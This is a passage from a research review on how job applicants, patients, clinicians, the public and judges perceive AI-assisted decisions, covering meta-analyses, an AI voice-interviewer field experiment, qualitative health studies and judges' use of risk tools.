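The results can be applied to doctors and judges only with caution. Gelbrich and colleagues excluded studies in which a machine assisted a human instead of replacing one, so they have no evidence on AI-assisted decisions. Algorithms also fared worse in roles that require high expertise, as medicine and law do. And buying something through a chatbot is a weaker test of acceptance than staying in jail on an algorithm's advice, because a shopper who dislikes the chatbot but wants the product can put up with it for a few minutes.

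The disadvantage of automated agents was smaller when the outcome was bad for the customer, and for algorithms it almost vanished. People subject to a decision may resent a refusal less when no other person has judged them. Yet participants in the robot court study rated the algorithm as less fair even though John Smith lost every time. They were judging somebody else's loss, and perhaps they wanted him to have a human hearing, which some people would find humiliating in his place.

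A follow-up by some of the same researchers suggests that embarrassment may affect how people judge automated agents. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) extended the search for studies to November 2025. For tasks that could hurt customers' self-esteem, people saw automated agents as no less competent than humans. When bystanders could see the customer struggle, automated agents' disadvantage in perceived competence grew from −0.141 to −0.418. If this carries over from customer service, a patient with an embarrassing symptom might welcome a machine in private, while a defendant questioned by one in open court would find it worse than a human. This is only a hypothesis, because a courtroom differs from a hotel lobby in many other ways.

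The follow-up also shows no further decline in the preference for humans. The average correlation for intentions towards the firm was −0.134, compared with −0.120 in the earlier dataset. This is only a rough check, because most of the studies are the same and the newer estimate adjusts for differences between studies.

### Job applicants who met an AI interviewer

A field experiment can observe people who have a real stake in the outcome. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that was hiring entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. Some applicants spoke with a human recruiter, some spoke with an AI voice agent, and some could choose between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision, and applicants knew this.

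The company received 70,884 applications. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, 67,056 of them were eligible and randomly assigned. The main results compare the 53,660 that went directly to a human or an AI interviewer. The other 13,400 or so were in the group that had a choice.

Of the applicants with an AI interviewer, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those with a human. The often-quoted 12% increase is therefore about one extra offer per 100 applicants. Applicants with an AI interviewer were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in one for at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted worse results from the AI. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in the abstract of a later version, *Voice AI in Firms*, that the people hired were no less productive.

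Applicants accepted offers at similar rates whether an AI or a person interviewed them, and were about equally likely to recommend the company to a friend. Of those who could choose, 78% chose the AI.

This seems to contradict the capability–personalization framework, since MIT's article lists job interviews among the contexts in which people resist AI. The framework could still hold if a first interview for a call-centre job is not very personal, or if these applicants considered the AI more capable. Either may be true, but if researchers can reclassify a decision after seeing the result, the framework makes no predictions because it can fit any result. To test it, they would need to ask applicants about capability and personalisation before offering the choice.

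The division of labour is a better explanation, because the AI asked the questions and a human made the decision. The AI did not supply a prediction or recommendation, so these were not AI-assisted decisions in the usual sense. The experiment provides good evidence that many people will talk to an AI about a job they want, but almost no evidence on whether they would let it decide to reject them.

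The measured preference also depends on who is surveyed. Most applicants surveyed expected AI to benefit them and society. Those with favourable attitudes to AI were more likely to choose it, as were those with lower scores in language and analytical tests. Some may have expected a machine to be more patient or less judgemental, but this cannot be inferred from their choices alone.

In 7% of the AI interviews the agent had technical difficulties, and in 5% the applicant ended the conversation because they were unwilling to speak to an AI. An average satisfaction score can easily hide a minority who object strongly enough to risk not getting the job.

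*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), a second recruitment study, found a much higher rate of refusal, with 75% of candidates invited to an AI interview not completing it. But candidates may abandon any extra step in an application, and the researchers found that completion had more to do with candidates' motivation to find a job than with their likely performance. Because the study had no comparison group invited to an equally demanding human interview, the 75% does not measure aversion to AI. It does show how much the 78% depends on counting only people who had already decided to do an interview.

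Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company after the study. The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis, and the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

### Following advice and accepting a decision

Gelbrich and colleagues found that people's behaviour was more favourable to machines than their attitudes were. Qin and colleagues found the reverse, and Zehnle and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

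Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of behaviour. Zehnle and colleagues classified 131 effect sizes as behavioural responses, but only 67 in their whole dataset measured actual behaviour. The rest of the 131 were presumably statements of intention. Gelbrich and colleagues counted intentions separately and found them to be much more negative than behaviour.

Qin and colleagues also combined studies of people in very different positions, including users who rely on an automated aid to detect targets in images and job applicants who judge whether an automated selection procedure is just. They tested many possible influences on the results, including study design and national unemployment, but not whether the participant was a user or a decision subject.

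The same behaviour means different things in the two roles. A doctor who ignores an AI's advice is exercising the judgement that the hybrid procedure is meant to preserve. A patient usually cannot ignore the resulting diagnosis in the same way, but can seek a second opinion, complain, or skip treatment.

Professionals often use AI advice less than they should. Jabarian and Henkel cite experiments in which people gave too little weight to AI predictions in radiology and fact-checking. A radiologist's reluctance to use AI is not evidence that patients are reluctant. Patients' acceptance of AI may even depend on believing that the radiologist does not rely on it too readily.

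The interview experiment is unusual in covering both recruiters and applicants. Recruiters gave applicants higher interview scores when the AI had conducted the interview. But when deciding whom to hire, they gave those scores less weight, and a language test more weight, than they did for applicants they had interviewed themselves. Whether recruiters appear to value the AI's interviews more or less than their own therefore depends on whether a researcher looks at the scores or the hiring decisions. The applicants were about equally satisfied with both kinds of interview and probably did not know that recruiters treated the two groups differently.

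For decision subjects, behaviour after a refusal is more informative. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* summarises two studies by Zhou and colleagues (2026), in which rejected applicants reacted better to an organisation when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection. This evidence is closer to contestability, but it still concerns attitudes rather than behaviour. Researchers could use an employer's records to check whether applicants who receive such a review are less likely to appeal or more likely to apply again.

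### What trust and fairness scales capture

Because behaviour is hard to observe, most researchers use rating scales. In Miederer and colleagues' data, answers on such scales were closely correlated. Customers' opinions of an agent, which include trust, correlated at 0.70 with their intentions towards the firm, and perceived warmth correlated at 0.63 with perceived competence.

High correlations can mean that a scale is valid, since people who trust an agent should be more willing to deal with its firm. They can also arise because participants answer all the questions in one sitting and carry a general liking or dislike from one to the next. A correlation of 0.70 means that the two measures share about half their variation, and some of that shared variation may come from how the questions were asked. Miederer and colleagues did not include behaviour in this analysis, so the correlations do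 not show how well any of the scales predict what people do.

Ratings that rise and fall together can still lead to different conclusions. In the medical experiments, AI affected trust more than willingness to follow the doctor's advice. A trust scale may therefore exaggerate the harm done by AI when a hospital wants to know whether patients will take their medicine, while a measure of willingness may understate it when the hospital wants to know whether they feel safe.

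Trust is especially hard to measure with hypothetical cases because it involves vulnerability, and a participant who reads about an imaginary mole has nothing at stake. Asking the question in more ways or adding items to the scale would make the answers more consistent, but participants would still face no risk.

Another weakness of fairness scales is that one rating can combine several judgements. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* lists what job applicants consider, according to organisational justice theory: whether a procedure relates to the job, gives them a chance to perform, is consistent, comes with an explanation and treats them with respect. An AI interviewer could do better than a human on consistency but worse on respect, and still get the same overall rating.

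Something like this happened in the Philippines, where applicants rated AI and human interviews similarly for stress, comfort and the quality of feedback, but found the AI significantly less natural. After an AI interview, 3.3% of applicants reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% after a human one. An applicant who missed a human presence and one who was relieved to avoid a prejudiced recruiter could have given the experience the same score out of ten.

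## Interviews with patients and clinicians

If a patient rates an AI-assisted diagnosis six out of ten, an interviewer can ask why they didn't rate it higher. In semi-structured interviews, researchers work through a list of topics but follow up on whatever else people mention. In focus groups, several people discuss the topics together. Researchers then sort the transcripts into themes.

### Six worries from 25 studies

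In April 2026, Hou, Zhang and colleagues published *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a synthesis of 25 qualitative studies with 528 participants. They searched five databases for work in English or Chinese, most recently on March 1, 2026. After removing duplicates, they had 11,958 records, read 84 in full and included 25.

Two researchers scored each study on a ten-question checklist. They would have excluded any study that scored five or less, but all 25 scored at least seven. A common weakness was the researchers' silence about their own role, since only four studies clearly addressed how the researchers might have influenced the work. The synthesis arrived at six themes:

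| Theme | Typical worries | Studies | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | Leaks, or uses the patient never agreed to | 13 | High |
| Limits of the technology | Errors, opaque reasoning, faulty medical records as training data | 11 | High |
| Relationship with the doctor | Less time face to face, less empathy | 11 | High |
| Trust and accountability | Nobody clearly answers for a mistake | 13 | High |
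| Ethics and equity | Bias, unequal access | 8 | Moderate |
| Future of AI in care | AI spreading and replacing staff | 10 | High |

Hou and colleagues graded their confidence in the findings by considering how sound the studies were, whether they fitted together, how much data they offered and how relevant their settings were. They gave the findings on ethics and equity a lower grade because the data were thinner and the settings less relevant. None of the four criteria measures how common a worry is, so high confidence that patients worry about privacy does not mean that most patients do.

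The review lists several limitations. Most of the studies come from North America, Europe and Australia. They cover very different kinds of AI, from software that reads scans to chatbots, so a shared theme may hide differences between them. Some of the original papers gave little context for their quotations, and attitudes may change as the technology does.

The synthesis is weaker at explaining patients' worries. Hou and colleagues argue that the worries reinforce each other, for example that distrust of the technology and anxiety about data form a "vicious cycle". This idea comes from a theory about how individuals, institutions and society interact. The interviews can show that patients have both worries, but not that one causes the other.

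Grouping worries into themes also hides disagreement. Under the theme of equity, some patients feared that people with little money or technical skill would fall behind. But in a British study by Litchfield and colleagues, Bangladeshi patients saw a translation and symptom-checking tool as a private way to raise sensitive matters. Some minority patients also saw AI as a way around human "gatekeepers" they thought were biased. Restricting AI to address the first group's fears could harm these patients.

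### Men diagnosed with the help of AI

In 2024, Berger, Håland and Solbjør interviewed 18 Norwegian men aged 59 to 79 with low-risk prostate cancer for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (2025). All had been diagnosed with the help of PROVIZ, an AI tool that analyses MRI scans to support the doctor's decision. The researchers used reflexive thematic analysis, developing themes by repeatedly reading and discussing the transcripts.

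When the men explained why they trusted the AI, they mostly talked about staff. One said he had been satisfied with his treatment at three different hospitals, for a hernia, a knee replacement and a shoulder problem. Another said that trust in AI "really comes down to trust in the person". Most felt no need to understand the technology themselves. They wanted a professional who understood it, could explain it in ordinary language and would vouch for it.

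Survey results are mixed on whether trust in an institution carries over to its AI. For these men it did, because the institution's doctors and nurses had treated them well. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest that medical schools include AI-assisted diagnosis when they teach students how to talk to patients.

The men's demand for human oversight depended on how much harm a mistake could do. They would let an unsupervised AI assess a broken bone, but not diagnose prostate cancer. In *Patients’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Acceptance, Challenges, and Use in Medical Care* (2025), some participants would similarly let AI perform minor surgical interventions on its own, while others wanted no AI in surgery at all.

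Participants still expected a doctor overseeing the AI to consider its advice. One man said his trust in the health system "would take a hit" if a doctor dismissed the AI's warning and the cancer developed a year later. Laypeople in the malpractice experiment likewise penalised a doctor who had overruled correct AI advice.

The men also expected to forgive a doctor's mistake more easily than a machine's, often remarking that "to err is human". They were answering a question about how they thought they would react.

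The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that good earlier care caused the men's trust. The men had all agreed to the use of AI, their prognosis was good, and the interviewers belonged to the research project that developed PROVIZ. Men with a history of poor treatment might have reacted quite differently, as Lee and Rich's interviews suggest.

### Who answers for a mistake

Two German studies asked patients about doctors who use AI. For *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Schneider, Liedtke and colleagues (2025) held three online focus groups with 18 members of self-help groups in 2021 and 2022. Each group discussed one invented case: an app that predicts the course of kidney disease, a system that guides a surgeon's incisions, or an alert system for people on ventilators at home. The researchers coded the transcripts using categories from the literature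 and from the discussions.

Hou and colleagues probably counted these 18 patients twice. Their synthesis also includes a 2024 paper by Funer and colleagues, with 18 German patients from the same three fields. Funer is an author of both papers. If the patients are the same, the synthesis covers 510 people.

Gundlack, Negash and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, ran six focus groups with 35 patients in and around Halle and Erlangen between June 2022 and March 2023. Participants first watched a video about a symptom checker, a tool that proposes alternative medication and a system that takes notes by voice recognition. The researchers took the main themes for their content analysis from the discussion guide and the subthemes from what patients said. Participants generally welcomed AI as support, but a dominant theme was that it could not replace personal conversation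 or an understanding of emotions. This may be partly because 31 of the 35 had a good or very good relationship with their family doctor.

Most of Gundlack and colleagues' participants considered doctors responsible for decisions that involve AI, although some also gave responsibilities to developers and patients. In the other study, one participant said that "whoever has the decision has the responsibility", and patients explained why they wanted a doctor to be responsible. If a faulty device harmed them, they might have to prove that it had malfunctioned, and they would have no obvious person to contact at the manufacturer, whereas they would have met their surgeon.

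These patients wanted somebody who could be found and held to account afterwards, which is part of contestability. That wish may help explain what people value in even a brief human review, which the court ratings left open. But the patients were discussing medicine, so it is uncertain whether defendants reason the same way.

Patients found it harder to trust when they imagined the doctor and the AI disagreeing. One participant in Schneider and colleagues' study said they "would be completely lost" and would lose trust in both. Participants in Gundlack and colleagues' study suggested more tests, a discussion or another doctor's opinion, and thought patients should not have to choose between two diagnoses. Most leaned towards the doctor, but a few would follow the AI if it worked properly and had been trained on representative data.

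Schneider and colleagues trace the indecision to two ways of seeing the AI. Patients who see it as a tool can trust it because they trust the doctor who uses it, but for those who see it as a second opinion, it competes with the doctor's judgment, and any disagreement calls the doctor's expertise into question. People who rate "a doctor who uses AI" may therefore be picturing different things. One of Gundlack and colleagues' participants compared AI to a scalpel, a tool that cannot disagree with the surgeon.

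### A right to be unreasonable

Schneider and colleagues also asked about self-determination, which trust and fairness ratings rarely cover. The home ventilation group felt most strongly about it. One participant described a person who wants extra air because it makes speaking easier, even though their device warns that it is too much. A carer must then decide whether to follow the person or the device. The participant claimed "a right to medical irrationality" that such a system would undermine.

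A more accurate AI would not solve this problem, because a patient may know the device is right about the air and still prefer to speak. It is less clear why the topic mattered so much to this group. Its members depend heavily on carers, which may explain it, but they were also the only ones who discussed the alert system.

Even accurate predictions can be unwelcome. One patient in the kidney group did not want to learn of a high risk of developing diabetes in five or ten years, and several patients cared about how a doctor would break such news.

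Gundlack and colleagues' participants disagreed about how much doctors should tell them about AI. Some wanted to know how a system works, how safe it is and what its drawbacks are. Others saw no need for consent if the results were sound. One asked where to "draw the line" in deciding whether AI had been used at all. Surveys find large majorities in favour of disclosure, but these figures do not distinguish patients who want one sentence from those who want a full explanation.

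### Clinicians in one NHS trust

Patients want the doctor to take responsibility, but doctors are less sure that they can. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis and colleagues, 2025) draws on individual interviews with 25 people and focus groups with another 15, all clinicians, administrators or AI developers at one NHS trust in the West Midlands of England. The researchers used thematic analysis and found that staff valued AI's speed but worried about accountability, transparency and bias.

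One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked how much of the blame for bad AI advice "falls on the developers". Another praised a system for spotting small nodules on chest X-rays, but expected patients to blame the doctor if it led to needless invasive tests. An administrator said that the trust logs every recommendation and whether staff follow it, but clinicians worried that the trust does not use these logs when it investigates serious incidents. When a patient asks what went wrong, the doctor who answers may therefore not have the relevant record.

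Unexplained results made this responsibility harder to fulfil. A biomedical scientist described software that flagged unusual red blood cells as a possible sign of a rare anaemia but gave no reason. Staff had to investigate by hand and were unsure how far to trust it. A senior doctor asked how to explain an alert to a patient without seeing the logic behind it, and the Norwegian patients were relying on doctors for that explanation.

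Staff also noticed errors that patients could hardly detect. A blood analysis system missed some cell abnormalities in patients from minority groups, so staff double-checked those results. Other staff reported that a voice-based triage tool gave too few alerts for people with strong regional accents. This resembles the concern that a robot court might misjudge defendants who speak a dialect.

Nouis and colleagues report that 28 of the 40 participants thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share it. These add up to 51, so at least 11 people held both views, which a survey that allowed only one answer would not have shown.

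The percentages are not good estimates of what NHS staff think, because the participants were volunteers from a single trust and the paper's figures conflict. One breakdown of the sample has 20 clinicians and another has 28. The results on transparency and bias list 16 people as 66.7% of the sample, which would be correct for 24 participants but not for 40.

The three themes are also prominent partly because the researchers began their analysis with five concepts, drawn from their aims and the literature, that already included accountability, transparency and bias. Staff's comments about the blood samples and the audit logs are therefore more informative than the fact that they talked about bias and accountability.

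### Patients who have met the AI and patients who imagine it

Hou and colleagues meant their synthesis to cover patients who receive AI-supported care, but none of Schneider and colleagues' participants and few of Gundlack and colleagues' had experience of such systems. The synthesis therefore mixes patients' accounts of AI-supported care with their predictions about it, which weakens its claim that patients' worries come from "lived experiences".

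Both the Norwegian men and the patients in the German focus groups wanted a human to make the final decision and to answer for it. The Norwegian men spoke of staff who had reassured them and explained their results, while the Germans spoke more about conflicts between a doctor's judgement and the machine's output, their data reaching the wrong people and, in the ventilation group, becoming an object of standardised care.

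We can't conclude from these studies that fears fade once people encounter the AI, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Low-risk prostate cancer is very different from depending on a ventilator. The Norwegians spoke to an interviewer alone, while the Germans heard each other's worries in a group. The German discussions also took place one to three years earlier.

Patients' "experience" of AI can also be very limited. Several of the Norwegian men barely understood what AI was or how it had contributed to their diagnosis. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), four of 51 patients reported earlier use of AI in diagnosis and 12 were not sure. For patients like these, experience may mean only that a computer analysed their scan.

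Researchers have tried to deal with this in different ways. For *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy*, Lagström, Krogsgaard and colleagues (2026) invited only Danish patients who had had the procedure with AI. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, an evaluation in NHS trusts, sets out plans to ask patients about their care and whether anyone told them about AI. Those who did not know will then read a short description of how their hospital uses it. Their answers before reading it will be about care they received, but what they say about AI afterwards will be a first reaction to learning that their hospital uses it.

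In *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (2026), a German focus group study, participants discussed imagined scenarios that affected them personally and explained why they would choose or avoid a radiologist who uses AI. The personal stake makes such scenarios less abstract. But the participants were well educated and keen on technology, which may have made them more positive about AI than the general public.

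*Is accuracy enough?* (2026) surveyed patients and health care staff. In written comments, staff said that working with poorly performing AI had made them trust AI systems less in general. In *Expectations and Requirements of Surgical Staff for an AI-Supported Clinical Decision Support* (2024), surgical staff imagining a future system were mostly unsure whether they would fully trust it.

Clinicians and patients probably learn different things from contact with AI. Staff see false alarms and missed cases, as in the West Midlands laboratory. Patients see the people who deliver the result and may never find out that the AI made a mistake. Their satisfaction is therefore good evidence about the care but weak evidence about the AI. Interviewing the same patients before and after they encounter a system, as Gundlack and colleagues recommend, would show whether their views change, but not whether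 the AI or the staff caused the change.

### Changing one's mind about a kidney

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports online interviews about kidney allocation with 20 members of the American public, held between January and July 2024. The participants had no stake in the decision, but their interviews show how moral judgements can shift during a conversation. Some engineers propose training AI on people's moral choices, and the researchers wanted to know whether simple models could capture how people make them.

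Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that sets the rules for allocating kidneys. They first said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons, explaining their reasoning. The patient descriptions covered the years of life a transplant would add, dependents, obesity, working hours, time on the waiting list and serious past crimes. The researchers analysed the interviews thematically, as Berger and colleagues did.

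Four participants changed their minds about which facts mattered. Two did so when the interviewer asked why dependents should count. Another had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, but during a comparison began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six participants were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients.

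Participants who gave the same answer could also have different reasons. Some counted time on the waiting list because it showed urgency, others because the patient had suffered longer, and others because first come, first served seemed fair. Half the participants used cut-offs or similar rules. For one participant, having any dependents mattered, but having two instead of one did not. A model that adds points for each dependent would misrepresent that person's reasoning, even if it predicted many of their choices correctly.

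The interview set-up influenced the answers. Before the questions began, the interviewer mentioned that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Several participants then used that range to decide when time on the waiting list should start to count. They might have chosen another cut-off, or none, if the interviewer had not mentioned it. Keswani and colleagues conclude that moral judgements depend partly on how researchers elicit them.

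These results are a reason to be cautious about studies like the Moral Machine, which recorded only people's choices. The results do not show how often people change their minds, because two of the three comparisons were likely to produce hesitation. Those two came from an earlier study in which many people had answered differently on different occasions.

Seventeen of the 20 participants wanted AI to be used cautiously in allocating kidneys, and most of the group also thought it could help. They disagreed about whether AI's lack of feeling was a strength. Some thought a machine would be more objective, including participants who suspected that being parents biased them towards patients with children. Others were frightened by the idea of a decision made without empathy.

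It is unclear whether the participants' later judgements were better than their first ones. Keswani and colleagues see the changes as learning, since people noticed considerations they had missed. But someone who has to justify an answer aloud may drop a sincere view because it is hard to defend. All 20 participants answered the same questions in the same order, so the study cannot separate these explanations or measure how much the wording mattered. Researchers could investigate by randomly assigning people to give reasons either before they choose or only afterwards, then having everyone choose again a few weeks later.

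## Interviews and observation in courts, welfare, lending and hiring

Patients usually know which doctor to ask about an AI-assisted diagnosis, but a job applicant rejected with the help of a screening program, or a family that suddenly has to repay its benefits, may not know whom to ask or even that AI played a part. Outside medicine, qualitative researchers have studied some of these people, the judges who receive risk scores, and the public disputes that follow when a system goes wrong.

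### Trust in the people around the system

Vereschak and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners, who build AI systems or manage their development, and seven decision subjects. Each interview lasted about 50 minutes. Five of the decision subjects had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services. All seven had been through a real AI-assisted decision, unlike participants in vignette experiments. The researchers concluded that trust in AI depends more on the other people involved than on the system's features.

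One job applicant distinguished between trusting a system and trusting those who use it, and thought employers should at least disclose that they use such a system. Most of the decision subjects thought a certificate for an AI system would be only as good as the organisation behind it. Several practitioners expected to earn trust by being open about how they had built a system, for example how they had prepared the data, but none of the decision subjects mentioned this.

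Decision subjects cared more about having some influence. The loan applicant wanted to negotiate with the system and point out what it had missed. Others felt that AI had "filtered out" people like them or turned them into "statistics". They wanted contestability, which an accurate or well-explained system does not necessarily provide. By interaction with AI, practitioners mostly meant that users should be able to explore its recommendations.

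A computer engineer who had applied for a job rejected the hybrid procedure and wanted either a human or a machine to make the whole decision, because mixing them left it unclear who did what. An employer could partly answer this objection by explaining how the work is divided.

Fourteen interviews can show that someone holds a view and why, but not how common the view is. The researchers recruited partly through colleagues and friends. Of the seven decision subjects, four were engineers or software developers and none was a defendant. The main conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers reported in detail on the factors that practitioners and decision subjects disagreed about and left out those they agreed on, including the AI's performance and errors. The study therefore does not show that decision subjects care more about the people than about whether the system works.

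### The reasons people give

Open-ended survey questions collect reasons from far more people, though in much less depth. In *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, Szafran and Bach (2024) analysed answers from the German Internet Panel, which aims to represent residents aged 16 to 75. In July 2021, panel members read about a computer program that banks, prisons, employers or job centres might use. In some versions the program decided alone, and in others a human used its recommendation or its analysis of the data. Panel members rated how fair the process was and explained their rating.

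Of 3,697 explanations, 3,404 were clear enough to classify. Szafran and Bach found 23 reasons in them, up to five in a single answer. The table shows the nine most common reasons and three rare ones:

| Reason | Answers | Share of 3,404 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person is unique, so comparisons are unfair | 745 | 21.9% |
| Data cannot capture a whole life | 600 | 17.6% |
| Only humans should decide about humans | 513 | 15.1% |
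| AI is useful as an aid if humans control it | 404 | 11.9% |
| The people involved should talk to each other | 388 | 11.4% |
| The data may be false | 252 | 7.4% |
| The data may be out of date | 225 | 6.6% |
| Using the data violates privacy | 222 | 6.5% |
| AI is objective | 169 | 5.0% |
| The human may simply follow the AI | 32 | 0.9% |
| Nobody can fully understand the decision | 25 | 0.7% |
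| AI repeats historical bias | 11 | 0.3% |

Hardly anyone in this survey mentioned opacity or bias, though researchers write a great deal about both. The figure for bias understates concern about inequality, since in another 134 answers respondents objected that sorting people would exclude some of them from jobs or credit. The answers were also short, with a median of 12 words, so respondents probably gave the first reason or two they thought of.

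Opacity may matter more to people once a system has refused them something. Szafran and Bach summarise a study by van Nuenen and colleagues (2022), who asked 663 people from disadvantaged or marginalised backgrounds about unfair treatment they had experienced from automated systems. They often complained about opacity, being denied jobs and other resources, or being put into the wrong category. The Germans were asked a different question, so the comparison only suggests that experience explains the difference.

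The most common reason Germans gave closely resembles uniqueness neglect, which rarely came up when Rossi and colleagues asked Americans about their concerns over AI in medicine. The wording of the hiring scenario may partly explain the difference. The program in it compares an applicant with people who already work for the company, which makes it natural to reply that people cannot be compared.

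Only 32 answers mentioned that the human might defer to the program. One person expected bank employees to follow it to protect themselves. Some respondents had no reason to mention deference because they had read about a program that decided alone. Even so, the low number suggests that most people may not think about deference unless asked, which could help explain why participants in the court experiments cared so little about how closely a judge reviewed the AI's advice.

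Four of the 23 reasons came mostly from people who considered the decision fair: that AI is a useful aid, that it is objective, that it serves a legitimate purpose, and that it rewards merit. People have expressed similar views about lending. Szafran and Bach describe a survey by Schoeffer and colleagues (2021), in which 196 people read about a refused loan. Respondents said the automated system treated everyone equally, though they also pointed out that humans had programmed it.

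When the German scenarios involved a punishment, such as dismissal from a job, people more often asked for a personal conversation, but they also more often mentioned AI's objectivity. Harsher decisions therefore seem to make some people want human involvement more and others want it less.

### When a larger study does not confirm the interviews

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns and colleagues, 2018) was an early study of how people see algorithmic decisions in areas such as lending, insurance and work. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) cites the earlier study's finding that people consider it unacceptable to base decisions about them on statistical inference. Yurrita and colleagues heard much the same view in their own interviews and then tested the finding.

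Researchers interviewed 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers. Amsterdam had planned an AI system to help officials decide which reports of illegal rentals to investigate first, but never put it into use. The interviewees read a news story about such a system in their own city. The researchers sorted the interviewees' comments by whether they concerned the decision-maker's ability, its benevolence (goodwill towards the owner) or its integrity (adherence to acceptable principles).

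Twenty of the 21 judged integrity by the basis for the decision. They wanted proof that an owner had broken a particular rule and did not accept a probability as proof. Nine also cared where the data came from, and one questioned the use of camera footage collected for another purpose. Nineteen judged ability by how AI and civil servants shared the work, and many of them wanted an official who could correct the system's errors.

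In the follow-up experiment, 223 people read one of eight versions of a similar case. The versions differed in whether a civil servant made the final decision, whether the system used rules or probabilities, and whether its data were public. Having a civil servant decide raised perceived ability and benevolence. Neither the use of rules nor the source of the data had a significant overall effect on perceived integrity, although 20 interviewees had stressed the use of rules and nine had stressed the source of the data.

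The discrepancy may have arisen because the interviewees had property at stake and an hour to think, while the online participants judged a stranger's case. The researchers had also planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small one. In most interviews, people did not name the feature that shaped their opinion, so the researchers inferred it from what they said and may sometimes have been wrong.

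The experiment also suggests that empathy may matter less to perceived fairness than the interviews imply. Interviewees said they wanted an official who would listen and show consideration. In the experiment, however, fairness ratings rose with perceived ability and integrity, and the researchers report no such link for benevolence. Similarly, in the robot court study, perceived accuracy accounted for more of the fairness gap than feeling understood did.

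### Judges on risk tools

Judges' views of AI advice matter because judges can ignore it. In January 2020, the National Judicial College, which trains American judges, asked whether AI "holds promise to remove bias from bail and sentencing decisions". Of the 381 who replied, 243 (64%) said no. In *Content Analysis of Judges’ Sentiments Toward Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Tools*, Fine, Le and Miller (2023) split the comments from 168 respondents into 325 statements and analysed them.

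The most common theme, in 84 statements, was that the decisions involve considerations only a human can understand. Another 73 statements expressed doubts about the data or the programming. One judge feared that a biased system would be harder to challenge if it were labeled "bias free". Judicial discretion came up in 61 statements, the need to hear the whole story in 39, and the fear of being replaced in 30. Among the more favorable statements, 48 described some practical use for AI, and 18 suggested that it might counteract judges' own biases.

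A judge could answer no to this question and still find risk scores useful, because removing bias is a very demanding standard. The survey also did not ask whether the judges had ever used a risk tool. Fine and colleagues conclude that the judges have an internal locus of control, meaning they see outcomes as depending on their own actions. Comments defending judicial discretion are weak evidence for this, since judges may defend it simply because the law makes them responsible for the decision.

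*Judging AI* tested what might make judges more open to AI by randomly assigning 317 judges, recruited through the same college, to read one of three messages. A message that presented AI as enhancing the judge's role increased their trust in AI, how useful they thought it was and their intention to adopt it. However, the message they read accounted for only 2% to 6% of the variation in these ratings. Earlier experience with AI was the strongest predictor of wanting to adopt it, but judges who like AI are also more likely to have tried it.

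These judges trusted AI more for research and education than for sentencing, bail or parole. A court system could therefore report that its judges were embracing AI even though they remained wary of using it for the decisions that matter most to defendants.

### Scores that judges ignore

Judges' general opinions of risk tools do not reveal how they use a particular one. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) examines how judges in Pennsylvania use the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state introduced in July 2020. The instrument adds up points for factors such as age and earlier convictions, giving a total from 0 to 18. For example, a person under 21 gets five points for age, and a person over 49 gets none.

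The judge never sees that number. If the risk is low or high, a small box on the form suggests seeking "Additional Information", which usually means a report on the defendant's background. These reports were meant to help judges find candidates for alternative sentences. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, as well as probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool and described it with words like "useless" and "boring".

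Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool, so algorithm aversion does not easily explain its neglect. Pruss attributes the neglect to how the courts work. Counties have different customs about when to order background reports, and judges were poorly informed about the tool. The sentencing commission had also weakened the tool in response to opposition. Between 2017 and 2019 it received more than 100 public testimonies, most of them very negative, and many critics warned of racial bias. The commission removed the most controversial parts one by one, including the display of the risk score, but a 2010 law still required it to introduce a tool.

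Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview, and they probably knew more about risk tools than most judges. But the commission's own analysis supports their accounts, since it also found no effect on sentencing. In experiments on the hybrid procedure, the judge always consults the AI, but real judges may ignore it. A Pennsylvania defendant who objected to the AI's influence, or took comfort in it, would probably have been reacting to an influence it didn't have.

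Observation can reveal behaviour that people may not admit to in an interview. Pruss summarises two ethnographies, studies in which researchers watch people at work for long periods. Angèle Christin studied judges and prosecutors with a pretrial risk tool, and Sarah Brayne studied Los Angeles police officers with crime-prediction software. In both settings, professionals feared that the technology would monitor their performance and limit their discretion. They resisted by stalling or by making the system's data useless.

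Professionals can also follow a tool selectively. In Kentucky, according to research that Pruss cites, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so a tool meant to reform bail increased racial disparities in release. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, staff who screened reports of child neglect looked at each case as a whole, which reduced the racial disparity that the algorithm alone would have produced. Human review can therefore make the same kind of system more or less fair, and a single defendant or parent cannot tell which has happened.

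### What people contest when a system harms them

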